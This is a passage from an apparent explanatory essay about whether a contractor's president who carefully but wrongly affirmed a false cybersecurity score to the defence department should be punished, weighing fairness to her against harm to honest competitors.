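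People who agree on all the facts about Pellworth still disagree on the last question, which is whether to punish an official who was careful but wrong. Suppose the president spends nine hours checking, asks everyone who works from home, and still affirms a false score because all of them forgot the file server. Some would say that she did everything anyone could ask, and that punishing her would teach other officials only that being careful won't protect them. Others would say that the firm won a contract it did not qualify for, that a competitor that reported its gaps honestly may have lost it, and that the drawings were exposed however careful she was. A law can accommodate both views by taking the money back from the firm without punishing her. This would not satisfy someone who thinks a senior official's word should be a guarantee. But to make it one, the defence department would have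 to say so in the affirmation, and it would probably find fewer people willing to sign.
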